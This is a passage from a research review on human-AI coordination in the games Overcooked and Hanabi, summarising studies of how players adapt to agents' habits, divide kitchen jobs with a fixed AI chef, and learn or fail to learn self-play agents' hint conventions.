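They then recruited 114 people online to play 20 one-minute games each, four in every kitchen, with a different agent each time they returned to a kitchen. Players earned ten cents per soup, and the average bonus was $6.74, or between three and four soups a game. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with agents trained by self-play, in a population, or with a model of human play. Players also preferred the fictitious co-play agent to all three, though only narrowly to the agent trained with the human model (p = 0.047).

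Strouse and colleagues also looked for habits in the recorded games. The fictitious co-play agent divided its cooking between the two pots about 55 to 45, close to the human players' split of about 57 to 43. The other agents strongly preferred one pot, as Carroll and colleagues had seen two years earlier. The fictitious co-play agent also spent more time moving than the other agents in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, probably because it collided with people less.

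Its successors still have habits. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with onions and tomatoes in which tomato soup takes many extra moves. Partners trained by self-play therefore make only onion soup, and a fictitious co-play agent that has trained with them spoils the plans of a person who prefers tomatoes. To address this, the paper adds training partners with their own preferences, even inefficient ones.

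*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* trains its agent in varied kitchens as well as with varied partners. With human players, the agent scored higher than five rivals, and players rated it less frustrating and less likely to interfere. Varied kitchens alone did not remove arbitrary habits. When below a pot with an onion, some of the self-play agents used as its training partners moved left, while others moved up towards the pot.

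### Eight rounds with the same partner

Most of these studies change the player's partner after every game, but the human study in *CooT* kept each partner for eight rounds in a row. Its 36 participants played with four agents in random order, for a total of 32 rounds in the ring-shaped kitchen. A round lasted 200 time steps, or about 40 seconds, so players had a little over five minutes with each agent. They could tell the agents apart only by colour.

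| Agent | How it learned | Average score per round | Players who ranked it best |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooT | From recorded games of agents with many kinds of partner, to adjust to the current one | 63.5 | 18 |
| MEP | With a population of partners chosen for variety | 53.0 | 8 |
| BC | By imitating agents that played well with their partners | 51.0 | 5 |
| HSP | With partners that had hidden preferences | 40.5 | 5 |

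At 20 points a soup, CooT's lead over the next agent was about half a soup per round.

CooT chooses each action partly on the basis of its last five rounds with the same partner, so its behavior can change between rounds. With artificial partners, its scores rose over roughly the first 15 rounds. Those partners had set preferences and did not react to what CooT did, so the improvement came from CooT. For human partners, the study reports only the average score over all rounds. If CooT's record of past rounds were cleared before each new one, any remaining improvement would come from the player.

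The BC agent carried nothing over from one round to the next, so its eight rounds are a cleaner test of human learning. The researchers recorded every game but did not publish a learning curve for these rounds.

Players could not reliably tell whether they or the agent was learning. One wrote that the BC agent "acts stupid at first but learns very fast". Another thought that by the last round the agent had worked out that the player liked to leave onions on the middle counter. The agent cannot learn in this way. These players had probably changed their own play and so put the agent in situations it handled better.

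The researchers used a language model to sort all 144 comments and then checked the results by hand. They counted nine comments on CooT that mentioned adaptation, and between three and five on each of the other agents. This suggests some people notice real adaptation, but the counting was loose, since one of the five comments counted for HSP says that its adaptation over time "is not obvious".

### Which workarounds have researchers seen?

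The best-documented workaround is to move out of the agent's way. Carroll and colleagues saw this only informally, in the ring layout, but players in later studies describe much the same thing. One of Strouse and colleagues' participants wrote that some partners seemed to get "stuck" until the player moved, and players in the *CooT* study complained that all four agents blocked them. Some players did not give way, and one described standing face to face with CooT for a long while.

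The players who kept out of the corner in Cramped Room had to know where the chef would go before it got there, so their behavior is better evidence of a mental model than giving way after a collision, which is only a reaction.

Players' comments show that some also leave items on counters for the agent. In the ring, the onions and the pots are at opposite corners, so a player can save walking around by putting an onion on the central counter for the partner to pick up on the other side. Several people tried this in the *CooT* study. One saw the MEP agent take the onions, but another complained that the same agent did not know it could. The difference may come from where the players put the onions or what the agent was doing at the time. Leaving items out can also cause problems, since the 2019 agents sometimes froze when people left plates in unfamiliar places.

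Some players took whichever job the agent left them, such as delivering soup while it filled the pots.

There is less evidence that players work around an agent's habits by waiting. Players often mention agents that wait, for example with a plate in front of a pot that is not yet full, but they say little about waiting themselves, except when they had no choice. One wrote that the BC agent stopped while both pots held finished soup, and that there was nothing the player could do. Many players probably let an agent pass before entering a corridor, since the tactic is obvious, but these studies do not record it.

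Players could plausibly take a fixed route too. After colliding a few times with a chef that moves clockwise, a player could walk clockwise from then on. Carroll and colleagues saw people give way, but they don't report anyone changing direction for good. A steady routine doesn't always help, either. One participant in the *CooT* study used the same strategy in every round with the HSP agent and found that the agent still worked against them.

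None of the studies describes a player who deliberately set an agent going by placing an object. The self-play agent that waited at the top pot would presumably have started cooking again once the player delivered the soup, so a player who understood the habit could have served that pot first. In the closest documented case, a player found a way to stop an agent instead. A participant in the *CooT* study noticed that CooT did nothing for a while if they took the soup it was going for. They could have avoided doing this afterwards, but it isn't clear from their comment whether they did.

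One participant in Strouse and colleagues' study called certain partners chaotic and could not find a way to adapt to them. Another said they found a good strategy almost instantly with some partners but needed quite some time with others.

### Choosing a partner's habits

A player does not need to discover an agent's habits if they can set them. McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, trained an Overcooked agent with an adjustable reward:

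r′ = r + ω₁d + ω₂p + ω₃s

Here r is the reward that both cooks receive for a delivered soup. Each of the other terms is 1 when the agent itself does a particular job and 0 otherwise: d for delivering a soup, p for putting an onion in a pot, and s for putting soup on a dish. The weights ω₁, ω₂ and ω₃ changed at random between training games, and the agent could see them, so it learned to behave differently for different weights. After training, a weight of 1 encourages a job, −1 discourages it and 0 is neutral.

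In a first experiment, 59 people played 45-second rounds with this adjustable agent, its weights all set to 0, and with a self-play agent. Teams with the adjustable agent delivered more soups in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, and most players preferred it in the other four. Its own behaviour kept changing during training, so it had in effect trained with a varied population of partners.

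In the second experiment, 116 people each played ten rounds in each of two kitchens. In three of the ten rounds, they chose how strongly to encourage their partner to deliver soups and to put onions in pots. In three others, the computer chose the settings and showed them to the player, and in three more it chose them but kept them hidden. For the last round, players picked which of these partners they wanted.

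After each round, players rated their partner on a 21-step scale. The table shows how ratings differed from those given to the hidden-settings partner at the same score, and how much they rose with each additional point scored.

| | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings visible, chosen by the computer | +1.76 | +0.39 (not significant) | +0.18 (not significant) |
| Settings chosen by the player | +2.09 | +1.55 | +1.39 |
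| Each additional point of score | +0.90 | +1.25 | +1.23 |

Players found a partner more predictable when they could see its settings, but hardly more enjoyable. When they could choose the settings, they found it more effective and more enjoyable. If a point is one soup, as in the first experiment, players valued control slightly more than one extra soup. In every kitchen, the researchers' statistical model predicted that most players would pick the controllable partner for the last round.

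The partner with hidden settings kept the same settings throughout, so players could in principle have learned its habits. They still rated it much less predictable than a partner with visible settings, which suggests that three rounds of about 45 seconds taught them less than seeing the settings on screen. But a player who reads that a partner likes delivering soup may rate it as more predictable without being any better at guessing its next move.

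McDonald and Gonzalez also found that in three of the five kitchens, players tended to choose settings that encouraged one job and discouraged the other, although different settings scored as well or better. The researchers take this as a sign that people will give up some score for a predictable partner. They may be right, but players had only a few rounds to find out which settings scored best. Control also raised players' expectations, and they gave lower ratings to partners that seemed to ignore the settings, especially when the players had chosen the settings themselves.

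Researchers can also make an agent easier to predict without changing its behaviour. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* adds a display that predicts the agent's next few moves and draws them as arrows on the kitchen floor. Players can then see where the agent is about to go without having to remember its habits.

### What the studies leave out

| Study | People | Games with the same agent in the same kitchen | What the researchers measured |
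|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues, 2019 | 60 | 1 | Score |
| Strouse and colleagues, 2021 | 114 | 1 | Soups delivered, preferred partner |
| McDonald and Gonzalez, 2025, first experiment | 59 | 2 | Soups delivered, preferred partner |
| McDonald and Gonzalez, 2025, second experiment | 116 | 3 or 4 | Score, ratings, choice of partner |
| *CooT* | 36 | 8 | Score, ratings, comments |
| *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity* | 73 | 1 | Score, ratings |

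None of these studies reported a learning curve for its human players or asked them to predict what their partner would do next. Most tested an agent with people who were new to it. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024), for example, players met one of nine agents each round in random order. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) cites people's unpredictable ways of adapting to their partners as a reason to test its agents with 25 real players instead of in simulation. Adaptation therefore contributes to the scores, but the scores do not show how much players adapted.

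Researchers could learn much more by occasionally pausing the game and asking players which way the chef will go, as Anderson and colleagues did with their tank. They could also let people play several rounds with a chef that always walks clockwise, then replace it without warning with one that always walks anticlockwise. Players who had learned the chef's direction would collide with it more often at first, while those who had only been stepping aside after collisions would do about as well as before. The increase in collisions would measure how much players had relied on their predictions.

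## Who does which job when the agent is weak at part of the task?

When a computer chef is slow or clumsy at one job, Overcooked players can do that job themselves and leave the chef the rest, without discussing it. If a player keeps picking up the finished soup, a chef that reacts to the state of the kitchen will spend more time on onions.

McDonald and Gonzalez (2026), in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, studied how this division of labor develops over 20 games with the same chef, far more games than in the Overcooked studies described so far.

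### Twenty games in one kitchen

The researchers rebuilt Cramped Room, the small kitchen with a single pot, and trained a chef by self-play. In training, the chef earned 1 point for delivering a soup, 0.3 for putting soup on a dish and 0.1 for putting an onion in the pot. Two copies of the trained chef playing together delivered about 7.5 soups a game. The chef's policy stayed fixed while people played with it.

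McDonald and Gonzalez recruited 29 people on Mechanical Turk to play with the chef and another 40 to play in pairs. Everyone kept the same partner for all 20 games. The researchers excluded people who were almost completely inactive or had left the web page for most of a game, which left 23 people who played with the chef and 18 human pairs. These exclusions did not depend on the score, unlike those in the Marvin game.

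The human pairs improved steadily. Teams of one person and the chef scored well below 7.5 soups, and their scores did not change significantly over the 20 games. But the people on these teams delivered a growing share of the soups. Since the total hardly changed, the chef must have delivered fewer.

Because the chef was fixed, this shift must have started with the people, so they were still changing how they played even though the score was flat. McDonald and Gonzalez present the study as a demonstration of their software, not a definitive experiment, and they did not test why people changed.

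The limit on bonus pay may have contributed to the flat scores. Participants earned 3 cents per soup up to $1.50, or 50 soups, so a team that delivered five soups a game would have reached the limit by the tenth game. The human pairs had the same limit and still improved, although a slower pair would have reached it later.

### A chef that can cook alone

McDonald and Gonzalez think people probably kept learning, but that this didn't show in the score because the AI chef can do most of the work alone. Two human beginners have to develop a shared strategy from scratch, so their score improves as they learn.

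Other Overcooked agents also tend to work alone. Paleja, Munje and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, found that leading training methods produced agents that acted independently of the human. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) describes an extreme case with two AI cooks in the Asymmetric Advantages layout. One used about 69% of its choices to load onions, while the other waited about 72% of the time, and the team still scored highly. A person in the second cook's place could learn a lot about the first without changing the score much.

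This explains the flat score better than it explains the deliveries. It also leaves a puzzle, because two copies of the chef did much better than a person paired with the chef, so a more skilful partner could have added soups.

Researchers could check how much people contributed by measuring what the chef produces alone. CoGrid's *Overcooked* documentation lists a single-cook version of Cramped Room. If the chef alone matched the score of the human-AI teams, people would have added nothing to the total, even if they carried many soups. A low score would be harder to interpret, because the chef had always trained with a partner and might behave oddly without one.

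### What covering a weakness would look like

People may have taken over the deliveries because the chef was bad at them. McDonald and Gonzalez did not measure how quickly the chef did each job, but an invented example shows how much this weakness could matter.

Suppose the chef needs 5 seconds to add an onion and 20 to deliver a soup, while the player needs 6 seconds to add an onion and 8 to deliver a soup. Each soup takes three onions. If we ignore walking and cooking and assume the two work at the same time, the time per soup depends on whose share of the work takes longer.

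| Division of work | Chef's work per soup | Player's work per soup | Time per soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chef delivers, player adds the onions | 20 seconds | 18 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Player delivers, chef adds the onions | 15 seconds | 8 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Player delivers and adds about 0.64 onions | 11.8 seconds | 11.8 seconds | 11.8 seconds |

In the second row, the player is idle for 7 of every 15 seconds. The best division uses that time by giving both cooks the same amount of work. If the player adds x onions per soup, this means

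8 + 6x = 5(3 − x),

so x = 7/11, or about 0.64. In practice, the player would add seven onions over eleven soups.

Taking over the deliveries raises the team's output from three soups a minute to four, and helping with the onions raises it to about five. The player therefore has to notice both that the chef is slow at delivering and that it would benefit from help with the onions. The second is easy to miss because the chef adds onions faster than the player does.

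In this example, strictly dividing the jobs is also no faster than not dividing them. If the kitchen had enough pots and each cook made whole soups alone, the chef would take 35 seconds a soup and the player 26. Together they would average one soup every 14.9 seconds, about the same as when the player only delivers.

The flat scores in the CoGrid study are compatible with a chef that was bad at delivering, because players could have covered for that weakness without raising output much. Suppose a player begins by delivering every other soup and adding about 1.9 onions per soup. Both cooks are then equally busy, and a soup takes 15.5 seconds on average. If the player later delivers every soup but stops adding onions, a soup takes 15 seconds. The player's share of the deliveries has doubled, but output has risen by only 3%, which would be very hard to detect with 23 people playing 20 games.

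Taking over a job also doesn't mean that the player is better at it than the chef. Suppose the player needs 10 seconds to add an onion and 22 to deliver a soup, and is slower than the chef at both. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) describes one traditional rule for dividing work between people and machines, which gives each job to whichever is more capable. Here that rule would give the chef everything, and a soup would take 35 seconds. If the player delivered and the chef added the onions, a soup would take 22 seconds, while the opposite division would take 30. The player should deliver because their disadvantage is smaller at that job.

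### People may prefer to deliver

Delivering a soup raises the score, so it may feel like more of a contribution than adding an onion. In *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), 287 people in the United States preferred AI teammates that let them contribute meaningfully and complemented their actions without dominating. They also strongly preferred agents that tended to defer to them. A player whose partner can make most of the soup alone may take over the deliveries to have something useful to do.

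McDonald and Gonzalez's 2025 experiment, in which people adjusted their partner's settings, gives a more direct clue. In Counter Circuit, players were split between two settings for their last round. One encouraged the partner to add onions and discouraged it from dishing up and delivering soup, which left those jobs to the player. The other encouraged the partner to do everything. Neither setting gave the best score, so players who chose the first may have accepted fewer soups in order to deliver them themselves, or they may have misjudged which setting would score best.

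A preference for delivering that players had from the start could explain why the share of deliveries grew over the 20 games, if players also got better at the controls. A beginner who wants to deliver may reach the pot after the chef has already taken the soup. The delivery counts cannot distinguish this explanation from a growing awareness of the chef's weaknesses.

### Taking over from a faulty machine

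Research on factory automation offers a clearer test, because the experimenters created the faults and so knew which part was weak. In *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* (Lee and Moray, 1992), people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could choose manual or automatic control. They switched to manual control when faults made automatic control impossible, but very few switched to automatic control when disturbances affected manual control, even when continuing by hand led to a catastrophic failure.

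Switching to automatic control took no more keystrokes than a manual command, so effort does not explain this reluctance. Lee and Moray conclude that people are biased towards keeping manual control once they have it.

If Overcooked players share this bias, some may try delivering for whatever reason and then keep doing it whether or not it helps. As more did, players' share of the deliveries would rise while the score stayed flat, as happened in the CoGrid study. The comparison is imperfect because an operator takes over by pressing a key, while an Overcooked player has to reach the soup before the chef does.

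Lee and Moray modelled the choice between manual and automatic control using people's trust in the automation and confidence in their own skill. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) tracked ratings of both in four experiments with a simulated plant. Together with each operator's individual bias, trust and self-confidence accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used three automatic controllers. The biases matched the operators' general attitudes towards automation.

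This suggests another reason for the growing share of deliveries. Over 20 games, a player may become more confident in their own cooking while their opinion of the chef stays the same. They could then take on more work without deciding that the chef was bad at it.

A player has to judge the chef at each job separately to compensate for a weakness in one of them. In their review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See call this functional specificity, meaning that a person's trust reflects what each part of a system can do. A player who judges the chef only as a whole has no reason to take over deliveries in particular.

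People may also divide work differently depending on whether they think their partner is a machine. Lee and See describe an experiment from 2000 in which Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan let people hand over a pump in a simulated plant either to an automatic controller or to what they thought was another operator. Both partners were in fact the same automatic controller. When people thought their partner was a machine, their decision to hand over the pump was more closely related to how much they trusted it. Lewandowsky and colleagues suggest that people feel ultimately responsible for what a machine does but share the responsibility with a human partner.

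In the CoGrid study, people spent 5 to 25 seconds in a simulated waiting room before playing with the chef, as if the researchers were finding them a human partner. The final questionnaire asked whether they thought their partner was a person or an AI. Those who thought it was a person may have delivered soups to do their fair share, while those who recognised an AI may have done so to make up for its faults.

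### Telling the explanations apart

The delivery counts show that people changed their play, but the rise could come from preference, growing skill, growing confidence or compensation for a weakness. Some of the evidence needed to distinguish these explanations may already exist, because the CoGrid study's software saves every state and action by default. Researchers could count how many onions each player added in each game. If that number fell as deliveries rose, players were swapping one job for the other. If it stayed the same, they were doing more work overall, and the flat score would be more surprising. The recordings could also show how long the chef takes to collect a finished soup when the player is not in its way.

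A new experiment could test whether people choose jobs by preference or to compensate for a teammate's weaknesses by giving them two chefs, one slow at delivering and the other slow at adding onions. People who compensate should take over a different job with each chef, while people who like delivering should deliver with both. Researchers could approximate this with the adjustable chef from 2025 by hiding its settings and discouraging it from delivering for some players and from adding onions for others.

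### When the agent's behaviour sets the roles

An agent can also influence who does which job. Science News Explores' *AI learned how to influence humans by watching a video game* describes an Overcooked agent, trained on recorded games, that learned to put a dish next to the stove, which led its human partner to use the dish and deliver the soup. A fixed chef with no such strategy could have the same effect by accident. If it usually fetches onions first, the dishes will be left to the player, and the division of jobs will partly reflect the chef's habit even if it looks like the player's choice.

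Agents can also settle into roles without any human involved. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, seven agents built on small language models learned to play Cleanup, a game in which players collect apples and have to clean a river. The researchers did not assign roles, yet three agents collected about 57 to 60 apples each, three cleaned and collected none, and one barely moved. Each agent had its own trained adjustments to the model. When all seven shared the same adjustments, every agent did about the same mix of work.

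Those agents learned together, so each could adapt to the others. With a fixed chef, only the person can adapt, and there is little research on how that person finds a role. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) says that relatively little research has explored how people and AI should share complementary jobs when their suitability for each job and their wish to do it change during the task.

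## Can Hanabi players learn the signals of an agent that taught itself?

An Overcooked player can see a chef's habits, such as always walking clockwise. In Hanabi, the most important habits are the meanings an agent gives its hints, and its partner sees the hints but not the meanings. Self-play can produce meanings that a partner would not guess. For example, one agent gave a colour hint to signal that a card should be discarded.

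### What a hint tells a partner

Good Hanabi players read more into a hint than its literal content, and a small calculation shows how much this can add.

Suppose that at the start of a game, when only the 1s are playable, a player gets a hint that one particular card is red. Three of the ten red cards are 1s, so the literal hint gives the card a 30% chance of being playable. But the partner chose to give this hint and not another, and that choice is informative too. Let r be how many times more likely the partner is to give the hint when the card is playable than when it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the card is playable is

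P = 0.3r / (0.3r + 0.7).

If the partner gives hints without regard to what is playable, r is 1 and P stays at 30%. If the partner follows the common human convention of hinting at cards that are ready to play, r might be 10, which raises P to 81%. An agent that learned to hint mainly at cards its partner should throw away might have an r of 0.1, which lowers P to 4%. A player who expects the human convention from this agent will play the card and usually lose a life.

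The rules don't fix r, so players have to settle it among themselves. *The depth of Hanabi* (vEnhance, 2023), a player's account of learning the game, describes casual groups at a summer maths camp that already shared a few ideas, such as that a hint means "play all" the cards it points to. They also used some form of finesse, in which one player hints at another's card that isn't playable yet, and the player between them infers that they must be holding the missing card and plays it without a hint about it. *The Hidden Rules of Hanabi* (Sidji, Smith and Rogerson, 2023) attributes people's advantage over AI agents to unstated rules of this kind.

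### From AI partners to human ones

Hu and colleagues designed a training method called Other-Play to prevent some arbitrary conventions. It shuffles the names of the colours between the two partners during training, so one agent's red may be the other's blue. A code such as "red means play your newest card" then doesn't help, because the partner may see a different colour.

*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) collected the published two-player scores of Other-Play and earlier agents. The table shows the agents that had played with people, along with SmartBot, a strong rule-based agent that had not.

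| Agent | How it plays | With a copy of itself | With unfamiliar AI partners | With people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional AI (2017) | Written rules | 12.6 | 13.8 | 15.0 |
| Implicature AI (2019) | Written rules | 18.9 | – | about 15 |
| SmartBot (2019) | Written rules | 23.0 | – | – |
| SAD+AUX (2019) | Learned by self-play, with an added training task | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
| Other-Play (2020) | Learned with shuffled colours | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |

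These figures come from experiments with different decks, partners and numbers of games, so small differences mean little. But SAD+AUX lost only about 3 points with unfamiliar AI partners and almost 15 with people, so doing well with other agents is poor evidence that an agent will do well with humans. Intentional AI, which uses an explicit model of the human player, had the lowest score in the table when paired with a copy of itself, but it scored higher with people.

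Pairs of people on the website hanab.live average 17 points, according to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021). Other-Play's 15.8 is close, but it comes from a small group of people who played one game with each agent, using only two different decks.

### Other-Play against SmartBot

Siu and colleagues compared the best learned agent, Other-Play, with the best rule-based one, SmartBot, in a larger study. They expected people to score higher with Other-Play and to prefer it, because its designers had trained it to cooperate with unfamiliar partners. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where most of the researchers worked, notes that Other-Play held the record score for a game between two AI agents that had never played together.

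The 29 adult participants each played a practice game, then three games with one agent and three with the other. The researchers varied the order of the agents and did not tell participants which was which. Participants rated the agent after every game and compared the two agents at the end. Sessions lasted one and a half to two and a half hours.

Scores with the two agents did not differ significantly (p = 0.71), but there were large differences between people. One participant scored 57 points more with SmartBot than with Other-Play over three games, or 19 points a game. The four participants with the next largest gaps, all at least 28 points, did better with Other-Play. Some of this variation is probably luck, because the researchers did not give everyone the same decks and some decks make a perfect score impossible.

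In the final questionnaire, participants favoured SmartBot on seven of the eight questions. They preferred playing with it, trusted it more, understood it better and felt that it understood them better. They also thought it was more reliable, played better and understood the game better. Opinions were split on the eighth question, mental workload. Comments suggest that some people found Other-Play undemanding because they had stopped trying to work with it.

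Three participants reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, and all three gave the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. Together they averaged 21.7 points a game with Other-Play and 12.3 with SmartBot. They may have disliked Other-Play because its hints puzzled them, or because a few odd moves stuck in their minds. A good score with an agent is weak evidence that the human understands the agent's signals, since a team can also score well if the agent interprets the human's hints correctly and the human takes the agent's hints literally.

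### Why experienced players disliked it more

Siu and colleagues divided the participants by self-reported Hanabi experience. The 10 less experienced players rated the two agents about the same. The 19 more experienced players gave Other-Play much lower ratings than the less experienced players did for teamwork, comfort and how well each side understood the other's intentions. Ratings of SmartBot did not differ significantly with experience.

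This would make sense if experienced players already have a firm idea of what a hint means. Someone who has played for years reads a single-card hint as a signal to play, which corresponds to a high r in the formula, and loses a life when the agent uses the hint differently. A beginner who takes hints more literally has less to unlearn. Siu and colleagues offer a similar explanation, based on research showing that experts make decisions by recognising familiar situations, which is harder when a partner plays unpredictably.

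They also find support for this in the scores, because players' experience was significantly correlated with the score in SmartBot's games (0.25, p = 0.002) but not in Other-Play's (0.19, p = 0.087). Both correlations are small, however, and the difference between them could easily be chance, so the scores add little support. The ratings are stronger evidence, but they come from a group in which most people considered themselves experienced.

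Other-Play may also be designed for the wrong kind of partner, one that has likewise prepared to cooperate with strangers. Siu and colleagues point out that human players usually agree on conventions before a game and discuss what went wrong afterwards. People in the experiment could do neither, because the agent could not discuss anything.

### Three kinds of partner

Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, had 94 students play two games with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with a learned agent. The designers of the rule-based agent, Piers, derived its rules from human play. The learned agent, Rainbow, trained by playing with Piers, whereas Other-Play taught itself by playing with copies of itself. After both games with each partner, students learned whether that partner was a person or an AI and then filled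 in the questionnaires.

| Average rating, from 1 to 6 | Human partner | Rule-based agent | Learned agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperativity of the partner | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| One question, close in meaning to predictability | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Feeling of being a team | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Own contribution and support | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

Students rated the rule-based agent nearly as highly as a human partner and found its play about as predictable. They rated the learned agent far lower than either. Knowing that a partner was an AI might have lowered its ratings relative to a person's, but this can't explain the gap between the two agents, because students knew both were AIs.

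Training with a human-like partner evidently did not make Rainbow seem human-like, and the way it was trained may explain why. In *Behavioral Evaluation of Hanabi Rainbow DQN Agents and Rule-Based Agents*, Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020) trained Rainbow agents with various rule-based partners and found that most played well only with the partners they had trained with, although one partner led to a much more general way of playing. An agent can learn how to respond to Piers without learning the conventions behind Piers's moves, and a student who plays differently puts it in situations it has hardly seen.

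Attig and colleagues developed their questionnaires to measure how people experience cooperation, and they do not report the games' scores. So the ratings can't show whether students disliked the learned agent because they lost with it or because its hints made no sense to them. Most ratings of Hanabi agents have the same problem. A 2025 study led by Siu compared people's preferences among several agents and found that the team's score only weakly predicted which ones they liked. According to Attig and colleagues, it also found that people rate agents lower for making dominated moves, such as throwing away a playable card or wasting a life.

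A player can recognise a dominated move without knowing the agent's conventions, so low ratings may reflect plain mistakes as well as misunderstood signals. The two are easy to confuse. If an agent discards a card that its partner has just hinted at, it may have blundered, or it may have taken the hint as an instruction to discard. Siu and colleagues suggested in 2021 that designers could add simple logical checks to stop learned agents from making obvious mistakes. These checks would remove some of the blunders but leave the agents' signals just as hard to read.

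Students rated their own contribution about the same with each partner. With the learned agent, those who thought they had contributed more tended to rate its competence lower. Attig and colleagues suspect that people tend to rate themselves well, and that Hanabi gives them little choice but to cooperate. If students blamed the agent for failed games, though, they would have had little reason to wonder what its hints meant, like the *Hey Robot* players who blamed the speaker.

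### Was anyone learning the code?

Scores in the 2021 experiment rose with practice, which Siu and colleagues attribute to people adapting their play. The clearer rise came between the first set of three games and the second (p = 0.009). Every participant changed agents between the sets, so knowledge of one agent's signals cannot explain it. People were more likely getting used to the interface or to playing with a bot. Scores also tended to rise from game to game within a set, while the agent stayed the same, but this trend just missed significance (p = 0.061) and growing familiarity with the game could explain it too.

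In principle, a player could learn a simple code very quickly. For example, a player might consider only two possibilities, the human convention (r = 10) and the reversed one (r = 0.1), and think the human convention is ten times as likely. A hinted card turns out to be unplayable 19% of the time under the human convention and 96% of the time under the reversed one, so each unplayable card makes the reversed convention about five times more likely relative to the human one. After two such cards, the player should favour the reversed convention by about 2.6 to 1.

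Real players face a much larger set of possibilities. Siu and colleagues mention that some Other-Play agents give a colour hint to make their partner discard their fifth card, whichever cards the hint points to. A colour hint might mean that the partner should play or discard any one of the five cards in their hand, which makes ten possible instructions. Number hints may follow another code, and either code may change with the state of the game. A player who checks only the cards that a hint points to could watch for a long time without finding the pattern. Players may also see patterns in hints that have none. Feedback is slow too, because players see one of their own cards only when they play or discard it.

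Three games give a player few hints to learn from. A team that makes a perfect score can give at most 29 hints in a game, so if the partners share them equally, a player sees at most about 44 hints from the agent in three such games. A team that plays fewer cards and discards more can give more hints, while a game that ends early has fewer. In the experiment with coloured dots, 44% of the people whose AI had reversed confidence scores had still not learned the pattern after 50 rounds. An experienced Hanabi player who meets a reversed convention has roughly as many examples and more to work out.

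Some players also stop trying to work out the agent's signals. One participant, whose hints Other-Play repeatedly failed to act on, complained that "I gave him information and he just throws it away", and then saw no point in going on. If the agent was treating those hints as instructions to discard, the player had seen the evidence needed to learn the habit. A player who understood it could have given that kind of hint whenever a discard would help, and another kind to get a card played. Overcooked players compensate in a similar way when they keep out of a chef's corner, but the Hanabi habit is harder to discover because players cannot see the agent's reasons.

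The Hanabi experiments described here gave people one, two or three games with each agent, so they show how people react to an unfamiliar partner. They don't show whether players would learn the agent's signals over thirty games. Siu and colleagues say that more games would be a useful extension of their study, and Attig and colleagues call for studies that follow partnerships for longer.

To measure the learning directly, such a study could ask the player after each of the agent's hints how likely the hinted card is to be playable. The answers would show what value of r the player assumes, and the game records would show the agent's actual value. If players were learning the agent's signals, the two values would move closer together, even in games that went badly because of the deck. To detect hints that carry information about other cards, the experimenter could also ask which card the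 player thinks the hint means they should play or discard.

### Taking the code out of the agent

Researchers can try to train an agent that has no signaling code, instead of waiting for people to learn one. Hu and several colleagues proposed a method for this, off-belief learning, in 2021.

In ordinary self-play, an agent estimates what its own cards are by assuming that its partner follows the same policy it does. This is how accidental habits become signals. Suppose that early in training, an agent happens to give red hints slightly more often when its partner's newest card is playable. The partner then gains a little by playing its newest card after a red hint. That makes red hints more useful in those situations, so the agent gives them more often.

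Off-belief learning breaks this loop. During training, the agent interprets its partner's past moves as if a fixed, known policy had chosen them, but assumes that both partners will play well from now on. In the first stage, that fixed policy picks moves at random, so its hints carry only their literal meaning (r = 1 in the formula). The agent therefore learns to treat a red hint only as information about red cards.

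Researchers can then repeat the training with the first-stage agent in place of the random player. The new agent assumes that past hints came from a partner who uses literal information sensibly. Such a partner will tend to hint at cards that will soon be useful, so r rises above 1, this time for a reason an outsider could work out. Further stages can build more elaborate conventions in the same way. Because each stage starts from a known policy, agents trained separately should end up with much the same conventions.

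An agent from the first stage should be easy to understand, since its partner only has to take its hints literally, but it would miss much of what a human partner implies. If someone hinted at a card to get it played, the agent would wait until it had proof that the card was playable, and a game allows too few hints to prove this for every card. Agents from later stages understand some of these implied meanings, but their conventions follow logically from literal play and may not be ones that people use. A person might still have to learn, for example, that an agent expects hints about discards more often than most human players give them.

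Most evidence on how off-belief agents play with people comes from tests with simulated human players. Hu and colleagues paired their off-belief agent with a program that had learned to imitate human games, with good results. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) offers more refined simulated players as a standard test for any Hanabi agent. These programs first learned to imitate 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, then improved through reinforcement learning with a term that kept their play close to the human style. They played better than pure imitations and still behaved like people. Researchers have also begun to test language models at Hanabi, as in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), and simulated players make it easy to check how a new kind of agent handles human-style hints.

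A simulated player built from recorded games imitates how people play with partners who share their conventions. The recordings don't show how a person plays in their tenth game with an agent whose hints keep misleading them, so an agent's good score with a simulated player can't show that real players would find that agent easier to learn.

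## When do players see intention in behaviour that has none?

A Hanabi player who takes a hint to mean "play this card" assumes that the partner gave it for a reason. In 1971 the philosopher Daniel Dennett described this approach, which he called the intentional stance. It means treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals, and expecting it to do whatever makes sense given them. One can also predict a system from its physical parts or its design. Someone playing chess against a computer rarely knows its program, but can often guess its next move by asking what a player who wants to win would do.

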